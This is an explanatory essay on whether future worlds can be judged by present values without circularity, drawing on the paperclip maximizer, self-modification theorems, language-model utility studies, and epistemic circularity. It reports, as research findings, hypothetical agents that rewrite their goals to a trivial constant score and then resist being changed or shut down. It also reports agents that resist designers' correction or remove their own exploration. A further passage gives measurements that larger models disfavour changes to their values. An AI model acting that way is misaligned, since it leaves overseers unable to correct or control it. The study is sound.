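# Whether a future world can be judged by one's present values without circularity

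## The objection and the terms it uses

People who write about the long-term future often call possible worlds good or bad, including worlds that will contain nobody now alive and perhaps no humans. A common objection is that these judgements settle nothing, because people can judge only by their own present values, and the beings of that future may have different ones. The dispute belongs to ethics and to the theory of agency, the study of how things with goals choose what to do.

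A speaker says that a lifeless galaxy, in which a machine has turned every star and planet into paperclips, would be terrible. A critic answers that the speaker has only described her utility function, the scoring rule that sums up her preferences. The machine has a scoring rule too, and by that rule the same galaxy is about as good as a galaxy can get. Speaker and critic may agree on every physical fact about the galaxy, and both may hope that it never comes about. They disagree about what her verdict is worth to anyone who does not share her preferences.

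The paperclip machine is a common example in writing about AI. An older version of the entry *Paperclip maximizer* on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first describing it in 2003. A later version credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a mailing list on which he wrote. The example would work with any other goal that humans would consider almost worthless.

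### "Value is Fragile" and the cosmopolitan

The exchange is best known from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and metamorals. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals. Yudkowsky claims that human value has many dimensions and that there is more than one whose loss alone would ruin the future, but he does not claim that every small departure would.

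Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A second mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, and so would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery while doing neither. A third might care about everything humans care about except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not quite know whether this last case is possible, and that he is mostly stating his conclusion rather than arguing for it, since the full case rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

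Joe Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would accept some of these futures, such as endless repetition of the best experience or blissful experience cut off from reality. If Yudkowsky is right about value, these people's values differ from his in somewhat the same way as the paperclip machine's do.

Yudkowsky attributes the opposing view to an imagined cosmopolitan, someone who tries to judge as a citizen of the whole cosmos. The cosmopolitan grants that the future might look bad by "provincial human values" but can easily imagine a galaxy of agents quite unlike us who find great value in their own goals, and is happy to let them pursue those goals. This view has a serious basis, which Yudkowsky's later encyclopedia-style entry *Cosmopolitan value* (2017) presents as a lesson from history. People have often met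 strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and later come to see that the strangers had good things of their own. Someone who has learned this lesson expects it to apply again.

Part of his answer is a prediction. He says he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he doesn't expect one if the goals that shape it are picked more or less at random. He expects paperclips, or something equally dull. In *Cosmopolitan value* he describes this as a disagreement about what would happen, not about how widely to extend one's concern. If so, observing the resulting galaxy closely enough would settle the disagreement.

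The other part of his answer concerns the cosmopolitan's own preference. "You want a wonderful and mysterious universe? That's your value," he writes. Some humans want the future to be strange, varied, and greater than the past. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips and would do nothing to bring such a future about. On this account, the cosmopolitan has stopped noticing that her preference is itself one of the broader human values, not a neutral standpoint outside them.

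Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, makes the same point with a parable in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Human travellers meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who explain that they would like to kill the humans for their resources but find them too strong. This baffles the humans, who expect every sentient creature to come to see that the wants of other sentient creatures matter. The drones reply, "that's a you thing". Soares concludes that the cosmopolitan dream is about others but is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars".

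These answers address someone who thinks the future may hold something valuable that a narrow human view would miss. The critic of the paperclip galaxy never claimed that it did. The prediction is irrelevant to that critic's objection, because both sides already agree on what the galaxy contains. The remark about whose value it is gives the critic a premise. If even the most generous human preference is only "your value", then so, presumably, is the judgement that a galaxy of paperclips is terrible.

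The two criticisms are easy to confuse in practice. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) repeat a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk said that the machines Page looked forward to would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over digital life-forms. The accusation could mean that Musk was overlooking something good about the machines' future, or that his dislike of it was merely his own.

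### Scoring a world

A utility function assigns a number to each possible whole history of the world, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers. The current *Paperclip maximizer* entry, edited by Yudkowsky and others (2025), gives the machine an exact utility function, which adds up the seconds that each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe.

The table below applies that rule to three galaxies and shows the results beside the scores given by a speaker who cares about living beings and how their lives go. The quantities are invented, and the speaker's scores are much tidier than a real person's would be.

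| Galaxy | What it contains | Speaker's score | Machine's score (paperclip-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations | Many kinds of minds leading varied lives, and 10¹² paperclips that last 10⁹ seconds each (about 30 years) | 100 | 10²¹ |
| Dust | No minds and no paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips | No minds, and 10⁴⁰ paperclips that last 10¹⁷ seconds each (about 3 billion years) | 0 | 10⁵⁷ |

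Scores can be compared only within a column. The machine's 10²¹ does not mean that it cares more about the civilisations than the speaker does, because multiplying all her scores by a billion would not change her choices. Both agents prefer the civilisations to the dust, the speaker because she values the people and the machine because it values their stationery. They disagree about the last row, which the machine ranks far above every other outcome and the speaker ranks no higher than dust.

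Her zero for the paperclips also shows that a score differs from a judgement of good or bad. She has nothing against paperclips, and nobody in that galaxy is suffering. She calls it terrible by comparison with what the same matter could have become. A utility function by itself only ranks worlds, because its zero point is as arbitrary as its units. Judging a particular world good or bad, which this report calls a world verdict, also requires some comparison, but not a complete theory of the good. In *Losing the Future* (2025), another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give a confident world verdict while saying that they are unsure what a good distant future would look like. They write that they are not so unsure that they "can't see a wasteland for what it is".

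The scores depend on terminal values, which are things an agent values for their own sake and not as a means to something else. The LessWrong essay *your terminal values are complex and not objective* offers a test for them. If you value something only because it serves a purpose, you should gladly give it up for whatever serves that purpose better. The essay's author can find no such purpose for love or art. By this test, paperclips are a terminal value for the machine, but its own intelligence is not, because it improves its intelligence only to get more paperclips.

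The distinction matters here because disagreements about means and disagreements about terminal values cannot be resolved in the same way. If the machine bends wire wastefully, an engineer can show it the mistake, and it should accept the correction because of its own goal. The goal of making paperclips is not a mistake of that sort. Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine would not decide that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it, because it would judge the function by that same function and find that keeping it leads to a great many paperclips. He expects some readers to hope otherwise, and counts this hope among the errors that his earlier posts were meant to remove.

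The speaker can do something similar when asked whether her values are the right ones to have. She may picture a world run according to her values and a world run according to the machine's, and find the first far better. This is self-endorsement, the use of one's own values to judge that they are the right ones. It differs from a world verdict, and a person can make either judgement without the other. Yudkowsky remarks that he used to be more ashamed of the values he held that seemed provincial. Someone who feels that way may be quite sure that a galaxy of paperclips would be terrible and still doubt whether she is entitled to the values behind that judgement.

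### Four claims in one objection

The critic's reply to the speaker is short, and it sounds like a single point. It contains at least four.

1. Dependence: the verdict on the galaxy depends on the speaker's values.
2. Circularity: the verdict is therefore circular.
3. Report: the verdict is therefore no more than a report about the speaker.
4. Deference: the future's own values should do the judging instead.

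Dependence has the most support, and much of it comes from people who share the speaker's verdict. If the galaxy is held fixed and her utility function is replaced with the machine's, the score changes. Soares uses his drones to make the point about concern for other minds. *your terminal values are complex and not objective* extends it to the cosmopolitan ideal itself, arguing that choosing a grand bargain among everyone's values over paperclips tracks nothing "universally canonical", and that even self-described cosmopolitans would draw up the bargain differently. But "depends" is ambiguous. A girl's belief that 17 is prime depends on her having gone to school, but 17 would be prime even if she hadn't. The critic may mean that the speaker would not have reached her verdict without her values, which hardly anyone denies, or that the verdict would not be true without those values. Swapping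 utility functions shows the first, but the second needs further argument.

The "therefore" in the circularity claim skips several steps. In the simplest case, an argument is circular when its premises include its conclusion, though there are subtler kinds of circularity. The speaker has so far given only a verdict, so the critic has to say which argument is meant to be circular. The argument might be that her values are the right ones and this galaxy is bad by those values, so it is bad. The first premise is then the problem, if its only support is that she endorses her own values. If she says instead that the galaxy is bad because nobody in it is alive to enjoy anything, she is certainly using her values, but she has not cited them as evidence, and the critic would have to show where the circle is.

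The critic needs a view about what "bad" means to get from dependence to the report claim. An astronomer's statement that a comet has two tails depends on her telescope, but it is still about the comet. The critic can defend the view that value judgements are different, and that "this galaxy is bad" means "I disapprove of this galaxy". But that view is hard to reconcile with the charge of circularity. If the speaker is only reporting her disapproval, consulting her own preferences is the right way to find out whether the report is true. A critic who makes both complaints has to explain how they fit together.

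Deference is a different type of claim because it recommends something. The case for it draws on past changes of values. A commenter on Soares's essay, summarizing the view of people who worry less about machines with other values, observes that we have benefited from such changes, including some that our ancestors might have preferred to prevent. The commenter also reports their complaint that the paperclip example gets its force from an unrealistic premise, that whatever AI systems bring about will be sterile and uninteresting. This is a fair warning about the example. A future full of creatures who like their lives is a harder case for the speaker than one full of paperclips, and some people today who defend handing the world over to AI have the first kind of future in mind.

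But anyone who appeals to the future's own values has to say whose values those are. In the paperclip galaxy they could only be the machine's, since paperclips have no values. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and that such a mind, given the chance, might stop any others from existing. Deferring to the mind that is left would then be a poor way to respect variety. If every verdict on a world only reports the preferences of the person who gives it, the critic also has to explain whether "the future should be judged by its own values" is an exception, and why.

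The objection can arise within a single life. Carlsmith observes that a person's heart may change a little after she reads a book or falls in love, and her later self may approve of what she now dreads. The objection also arises between generations, where people may hope for values to change. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* includes the wish that our children will have "values and goals that would make me boggle".

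## How an agent scores a future in which its goals have changed

For an agent that can rewrite its own goals, the critic's objection is a practical problem. To decide whether to make a change, the agent has to score a future in which it has a different utility function. It could use either its current utility function or the future one, and the change may score well under one and badly under the other.

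Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what follows from each choice. They wanted to know which designs would lead an AI system to replace a difficult goal with a trivial one if it could edit its own source code, but their mathematics applies to any agent that chooses by expected utility.

### The model

At each time step in the model, the agent acts and then receives an observation. It has beliefs about how likely each observation is, given everything that has happened so far, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action. At each step, its utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The value of a future is the sum of these scores, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The best possible future scores 1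 at every step, so its value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Unusually, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks the function it already has. A new function usually changes the agent's behaviour, because from then on the agent does whatever is best by that function. No real agent has this much control over itself, but Everitt and colleagues exaggerate on purpose, because if an agent that could make any change at any moment would choose not to, an agent with fewer opportunities should be no more worrying.

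Write u₁ for the utility function at the start, u₂ for the one at the next step, and so on, and write h₁, h₂, … for the history up to the end of each step. The agent can then value its future in three ways:

- Hedonistic: E_same[ u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + … ]
- Ignorant: E_same[ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ]
- Realistic: E_new[ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ]

E is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Under E_same, the agent predicts the future as if its present policy would make all its later choices. Under E_new, it predicts that each later choice will come from whatever policy it has by then.

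The hedonistic agent scores each part of the future with the utility function it will have at that time. The ignorant agent scores everything with its current utility function but overlooks how a change of goal would affect its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how its behaviour would change.

### The gardener

Suppose an agent's only goal is to have flourishing gardens. It can keep this goal or swap it for a utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1. If it keeps the goal, it will look after the gardens, and its current utility function gives that future 0.6 out of a possible 1. If it swaps, it will have no reason to water anything. Some plants will survive on their own, and its current function gives that future 0.1.

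| Agent | Function that does the scoring | Predicted behaviour after a swap | Score for keeping | Score for swapping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Gardening as before | 0.6 | 1 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | Current | Gardening as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | Current | Neglect | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent's choice does not depend on its mistaken forecast that it will go on gardening. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its own behaviour correctly. Such an agent could foresee every dead rosebush and would still swap, because the function it is about to adopt assigns dead rosebushes a value of 1.

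A realistic agent scores the neglected gardens at 0.1 before it swaps goals, but it will be perfectly satisfied with them afterwards. Neither judgment involves a mistake in arithmetic or about the plants.

The hedonistic rule is a simple version of deference, the critic's proposal that we judge a future by its own values. As the example shows, an agent that can choose the future's values and then defers to them can make any future perfect by choosing values that anything would satisfy. The critic can reply that she would defer only to values that came about in some better way. She then needs a reason to prefer some origins to others, and she can't get it from the future values, because the swapped agent approves of the origin of its values along with everything else.

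### The three theorems

Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the hedonistic gardener's choice. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that always switches to the function that gives everything 1. After the switch, every term in the hedonistic sum is 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ). No term can exceed 1, so no policy can do better. This total is the same whatever the agent does in the world.

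Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that plays through a text interface. Its designers reward it for legal moves and for winning, and expect it to look for good moves. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic program would send the command. After that, it might care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its scores could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switched it off, and they leave open which would happen.

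Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that are identical except that, at one step, they make different changes to the agent. The agent predicts that its present policy will make all later choices whatever changes it has made, and by assumption those changes affect neither the world's responses nor the scores. The two sums are therefore equal term by term. An ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal or to preserve it, so it may change it by accident. The paper also counts physical damage as self-modification, for example when a Mars rover drives into a rock and harms its computer.

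By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is the best one by u₁, then every policy it later adopts will also make the best choices by u₁. The proof is by induction, and the first choice is best by assumption. Now suppose that the agent is still choosing well and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting that policy would give it a lower expected u₁ score than keeping its initial policy. An agent that is choosing well would therefore adopt only policies that also choose well, and the same argument applies at the next step.

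The theorem allows some changes. A realistic gardener may rewrite itself to think faster, or replace its utility function with one that halves every score, since neither change would make it a worse gardener. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, so the agent might adopt a policy under which it would act terribly in circumstances its own choices will never bring about.

### What the success of the realistic agent amounts to

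According to the paper's abstract, the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. A supporter of world verdicts can't use this result to prove to the critic that judging the future by one's present values is correct, because Everitt and colleagues define an agent's performance as the u₁ score it can really expect, and openly assume that u₁ captures what its designers want. The realistic agent maximises exactly this quantity, so its good performance is, in their words, "nearly tautological".

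The hedonistic gardener would have won if performance had meant the score an agent gives its own life by the function it ends up with. It would have scored 1, and the realistic gardener 0.6. Mathematics can't determine which measure to use, so someone has to choose one before calculating anything, and that choice is very close to what the speaker and the critic are arguing about.

The theorem shows that scoring the future by one's current function is consistent. An agent that does so will not choose to abandon its goal, and it can carry out a long plan without its later selves undoing the work. But this holds for every goal that the model allows. A realistic paperclip maximizer would protect its paperclips for the same reason that the realistic gardener protects its roses. Everitt and colleagues remark that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility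 function is bad".

They also list cases in which a realistic agent would cause problems for its designers. If the designers had made an error in u₁, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they had built it to update its utility function as it learned more about what they wanted, it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learned, although one can find out what one values without replacing one's values. And if they had made it try things out occasionally, even though this lowered its expected score, it might remove that behaviour.

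### Earlier arguments for keeping one's goal

Steve Omohundro made the basic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). As Everitt and colleagues summarise it, a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is still working towards it, so an agent that cares about the goal will want to keep it. Omohundro presented this as a drive that any sufficiently intelligent system would have. Everitt and colleagues agree with the reasoning but add two conditions. The agent has to foresee what a change would do to its behaviour, which the ignorant gardener fails to do, and it has to judge the result by its current utility function, which the hedonistic gardener fails to do.

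People reason in much the same way about drastic changes to themselves. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* contrasts a dislike of spinach with an objection to murder. If the only thing wrong with eating spinach is the displeasure, nothing else of value depends on the dislike. But someone offered a pill that would make her want to murder people should refuse it, scoring the future as the realistic gardener does. Her future self would enjoy the murders, but her present self objects to the murders themselves, not to how she would feel about them.

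Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which came after Omohundro's informal argument and before the theorems of Everitt and colleagues, is mainly about agents that tamper with their own observations to get a high score. Hibbard designed utility functions that would give an agent no reason to do this, then proved that the agent would not rewrite those functions (Proposition 4). He assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

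The proof is by contradiction. If handing over to a new policy were strictly better, the new policy would have to do something better than the original after at least one observation. But by definition the original policy picks the best available combination of action and successor after every observation, so the new policy can't do better.

Hibbard defends the requirement of a strict improvement by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for nothing. Everitt and colleagues observe that his result holds even for ignorant agents, and the requirement is the reason. The ignorant gardener scores both options at 0.6, so it sees no strict improvement in swapping and keeps its goal without understanding what a swap would do to the gardens. Their own theorem drops the requirement and shows that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

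Hibbard quotes a related conclusion from Jürgen Schmidhuber about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The machine can change its utility function only if it first proves that the change "is useful according to the present utility function". This is a more careful claim than "agents keep their goals", because changing a goal is sometimes useful according to the present function.

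### When the current function favours its own replacement

Everitt and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that neither what the agent observes nor how it scores a history can depend on which changes it has made to itself. So nobody else can react to the agent's new goal, and the agent can't value having a particular goal as an end in itself. Hibbard gets a similar effect by not letting the environment read the agent's program. Neither restriction holds for people, and either can fail for machines.

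The simplest exception is when someone rewards the agent for changing its goal. Suppose a donor offers to have professionals care for the gardens forever, but only if the gardener swaps its goal for the function that gives everything 1. The gardener's current function gives professional care 0.9 and the gardener's own work 0.6, so a realistic gardener will accept. Threats work the same way. If a vandal will destroy every plant unless the gardener swaps, the gardener may be choosing between a future worth 0 and neglected gardens worth 0.1, so it will swap. In both cases the other party must care about the goal itself. If the donor only wanted the gardener to stay off a certain lawn, the gardener could do that without changing its goal.

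Other changes of goal are useful because they make a commitment believable. Derek Parfit describes an extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. Giving in may not save them, because the robber has a reason to kill anyone who could help the police. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time, then begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out and had better leave before the police arrive.

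The drug changes how the man chooses more than what he values, so in the model's terms he has altered his policy, and perhaps also his utility function. The same reasoning applies to a change to either. The man takes the drug because he loves his children, and he judges his drugged behaviour by that love, not by what he will think of it once drugged. The plan also works only if the robber can tell that the drug has taken effect. Otherwise, the man would have made himself useless to his children for nothing.

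The remaining exceptions involve utility functions that refer to themselves. A person may want to love music for its own sake, and may want this even apart from the pleasant evenings it would bring. A gardener's utility function could likewise include a bonus for futures in which the gardener has some other goal, and a large enough bonus would lead the gardener to swap goals. Everitt and colleagues mention that designers could also prevent dangerous changes by having the utility function penalise them, but they prefer not to, since some changes are beneficial and it may be hard to write a penalty that spares exactly those.

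An agent's current utility function can refer to its future one. The current function might, for example, rate a world exactly as highly as the agents living in it do. A realistic agent with this function would act like the hedonistic gardener and adopt values that anything satisfies, while still scoring the future by its current function. So an agent can sometimes score the future by its present values and defer to future values at the same time. A critic who wants a future to be judged by the values of those living in it may be applying a present value of her own.

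None of these exceptions gives an agent a reason to stop judging futures by its current function. The gardener sells its goal because the gardens will do better, and the father gives up his rationality in order to protect his children. But the exceptions show that "an agent will keep its goal" is a prediction about ordinary circumstances, which can fail when others are watching or when the goal is partly about the agent.

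### How language models rate changes to their own values

The agents in these proofs are idealisations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure something similar in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, the newest from late 2024.

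From the answers they estimated a utility function for each model. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because models do not always answer the same way. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when the averages are equal, and it approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. If a model's answers were haphazard, no choice of averages would predict them well. In the version of the study published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the comparisons held back for testing in the case of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

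One test of a model's attitude to value change takes pairs of outcomes and describes, for each pair, a future in which the model's preference between them has reversed. The severity of the reversal is the gap between the model's original utilities for the two outcomes. Coming to prefer a kayak to a horse might be a mild reversal, and coming to prefer an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty a severe one. The test estimates the model's utility for these futures along with all the other outcomes, then calculates the correlation between severity and utility. A negative correlation means that the model tends to rate a future lower the more severe the reversal. This correlation is called a corrigibility score, where corrigibility means the willingness to accept such changes.

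Mazeika and colleagues found that the score fell as models grew. In the first version of the paper, the correlation between the score and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.64 across models. They describe larger models as less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values, but add that the results do not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

The garden example helps to interpret the score. A hedonistic agent would have no reason to mind a severe reversal more than a mild one, since it would judge the outcome by its new preferences. An ignorant agent wouldn't mind the severe one more either. Only the realistic agent should object more as the reversal becomes more severe, at least if it expects to act on the new preference. The trend among larger models is therefore in the direction realistic scoring predicts.

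But a model may give a low rating to any sentence about wanting asteroid strikes just because such sentences sound bad, without considering what it would do after the change. The score is also a correlation, so it measures whether the model rates severe reversals lower than mild ones, not whether it dislikes reversals in general. A model could rate all of these futures above a small benefit, such as a free kayak, and still get a strongly negative score.

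Later criticism has focused on the estimated utilities that the score depends on. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined part of the study but let a model express indifference, and the original findings did not replicate. That part concerned how models trade off lives in different countries, not value change, but the original study used forced choices for both. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models that could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model.

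Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They noticed that a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whatever order the options appear in, so they asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always says "A" then counts as indifferent. The averaged answers also fitted a utility function much better. Averaging does not help, however, when a model consistently picks one outcome when forced to choose but would have answered "depends" if it could.

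Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the original study, making 100 ladders of seven steps, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model values what an outcome offers, it should choose the stronger versions at least as often as the weaker ones. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the smallest passed in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

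The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Even so, coherence did not increase steadily with size, although the original study had led people to expect that it would. The result also makes the value-change score harder to trust, because the severity of a reversal is a difference between two estimated utilities, and that difference means little if a small change to either outcome would have shifted the estimates unpredictably.

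It is also unclear how much these ratings affect what a model does. The experiments in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) attached consequences that the model had ranked either high or low to pieces of its work. Blind judges found the work no better when the model had ranked the consequence high. If the same is true of value change, a model could rank a future with reversed preferences last and still do nothing to avoid it.

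## When judging by one's own values is circular and when it is not

The realistic gardener's success was nearly tautological because it was measured by the gardener's own starting goal. A critic may suspect that every verdict on a future world works like this. The speaker finds that the paperclip galaxy scores badly by her values and declares it bad. But people use the word "circular" for several different faults, and the speaker could be arguing for either of two conclusions, one about the galaxy and one about her values.

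### Three kinds of circular argument

An argument is premise-circular when its conclusion is among its premises. The simplest example is "The galaxy is terrible, therefore the galaxy is terrible." This argument is valid, since the premise can't be true while the conclusion is false, but nobody could learn anything from it. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers this the most damaging kind of circularity. In practice the premise usually rewords the conclusion, and it can be hard to say when a premise merely restates it. Fulmer (2024), in *Is Validity Circular?*, remarks that premise circularity, unlike validity, lacks a good definition.

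An argument is rule-circular when it uses a method of reasoning to support that same method. Suppose someone argues that learning from experience will work tomorrow because it has always worked before. Her premises don't include her conclusion, but she relies on learning from experience to infer it. Alston describes a closely related fault that concerns sources of belief. For example, someone who wants to know whether eyesight is reliable might check another person's report of a goldfinch outside by looking out the window. If she sees the goldfinch and counts the report as a success, she has used eyesight to test eyesight. Using a camera would not avoid the problem, because someone would have to look at the photographs.

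An argument begs the question when it relies on something its audience would grant only if they already accepted the conclusion. The same argument can therefore beg the question for one audience but not another. Lander University's guide *Petitio Principii* treats begging the question as a fault in debate, and circular reasoning as a fault in how a person comes to know something. Sgaravatti (2013) also treats circularity as relative, but to the evidence a particular thinker has.

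The speaker's argument about the galaxy might go like this:

1. Nobody is alive in this galaxy, though its matter could have supported countless lives.
2. Any galaxy like that is terrible.
3. So this galaxy is terrible.

The first premise is a fact about the galaxy, and the second is a general claim that mentions no particular galaxy, so neither is the conclusion. The objection that the second premise already contains the conclusion, because it covers every such galaxy, applies to every valid argument, so it is no special problem for this one. Fulmer traces the worry that all valid arguments are circular back to John Stuart Mill. The argument isn't rule-circular either, because it uses the speaker's values without trying to support them.

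The argument begs the question against the paperclip machine, which would reject the second premise, but every argument begs the question against someone. Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no series of justifications can start from nothing and persuade a perfectly empty mind.

Her argument about her own values is different:

1. A world run by my values would be the best one, by my values.
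2. Whatever is best by my values really is best.
3. So my values are the right ones.

This argument is premise-circular because its second premise, that her values get things right, is what she set out to show. She could drop that premise, picture the worlds that various values would produce, and judge which is best. The argument would then be rule-circular, because she would be using her values as the method for supporting them. Either way, the argument begs the question against anyone who wanted to know whether her values were the right ones.

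### Tests that could not have failed

Calling the second argument rule-circular doesn't explain what is wrong with it. People routinely check their eyesight with their eyes, and few philosophers object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemic Circularity* describes a case from Jonathan Vogel that helps to show the fault. Roxanne has never checked her car's fuel gauge. One day she reads "F" and concludes that the tank is full. She notes that the gauge read "F" and the tank was full, and counts this as a success. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

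Her mistake is relying on a test that a broken gauge would have passed just as easily. The problem isn't that she has failed to convince a doubter, since nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Thomas Reid made a similar point in the eighteenth century about asking a man whether he is honest, since a liar will say yes just as an honest man will.

These cases suggest that a test supports a conclusion only if its result would have been less likely had the conclusion been false. Roxanne could have used a dipstick, which might have shown an empty tank even when the gauge read "full".

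The speaker's verdict on the world meets this criterion. If she had looked more closely and found thriving cities among the paperclips, she would have changed her verdict without changing her values, so the verdict carries information about the galaxy.

Using one's own values to check whether they are the right ones is circular. A machine that valued only paperclips would also conclude that its values were right. There are exceptions, such as a gardening machine whose gardens would do better if it had another goal, since its own values would favor the change. But almost any values would pass this check, so passing it is very little evidence that one's values are better than others.

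A future world's verdict on itself can also fail the test. Once the hedonistic gardener has swapped goals, it approves of every garden, so its approval carries no information about the roses. A future's approval of itself may likewise be uninformative in a way that the speaker's disapproval is not. Whether it is uninformative depends on what else the beings of that future would have approved of.

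Meeting the criterion clears the speaker of circularity, but it does not show that her values are correct. The machine's verdict also varies with the world, since it would rate a galaxy of dust very low. Both verdicts carry information about the galaxy, yet they conflict. Looking at more galaxies could correct the speaker's first premise, but it would not test her second, that lifeless galaxies of this sort are terrible.

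### Methods that recommend themselves

The same distinction arises for beliefs. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) imagined someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. She wants the most accurate one, but she has to estimate how accurate each method is, because if she knew the facts she wouldn't need the methods' estimates. To estimate their accuracy, she needs an inductive method. Lewis compares her to a shopper choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, who must already know which one to read to find out which one to read.

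Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Scoring rules, which penalise forecasts for their errors, show how common this can be. Suppose that a forecaster gives rain a probability of x, and that the penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. Someone who believes in rain to degree p expects a forecast of x to incur a penalty of

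p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term on the right is the same for every forecast. The second is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so each believer expects the lowest penalty from forecasting her own degree of belief. Here are the figures for three believers.

| Degree of belief in rain | Expected penalty for forecasting 0.5 | Expected penalty for forecasting 0.7 | Expected penalty for forecasting 0.9 |
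|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The believer at 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for her own forecast and 0.25 for either of the others, so she will judge her own forecast best. Each of her two rivals will likewise judge their own best. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Not every rule is proper. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, the believer at 0.7 would expect 0.42 for her own forecast and only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so she would expect to do better by claiming to be certain.

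Under the squared rule, the believers can settle their disagreement by watching the weather, but not by asking who expects to do best. If each repeats the same forecast for 100 days and it rains on 50 of them, the average penalties are 0.25, 0.29 and 0.41, and the believer who forecast 0.9 comes last despite having expected to come first.

Immodesty is therefore a poor reason to trust a method. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable and sees the answer "Yes". "Immodesty is too easy to come by," he writes. But a lack of immodesty is a good reason to distrust a method. Someone who trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate should switch to the rival. If the rival also rates another method as more accurate, she should switch again, and she can stop only at a method that rates no other above itself. Lewis concludes that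 immodesty is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

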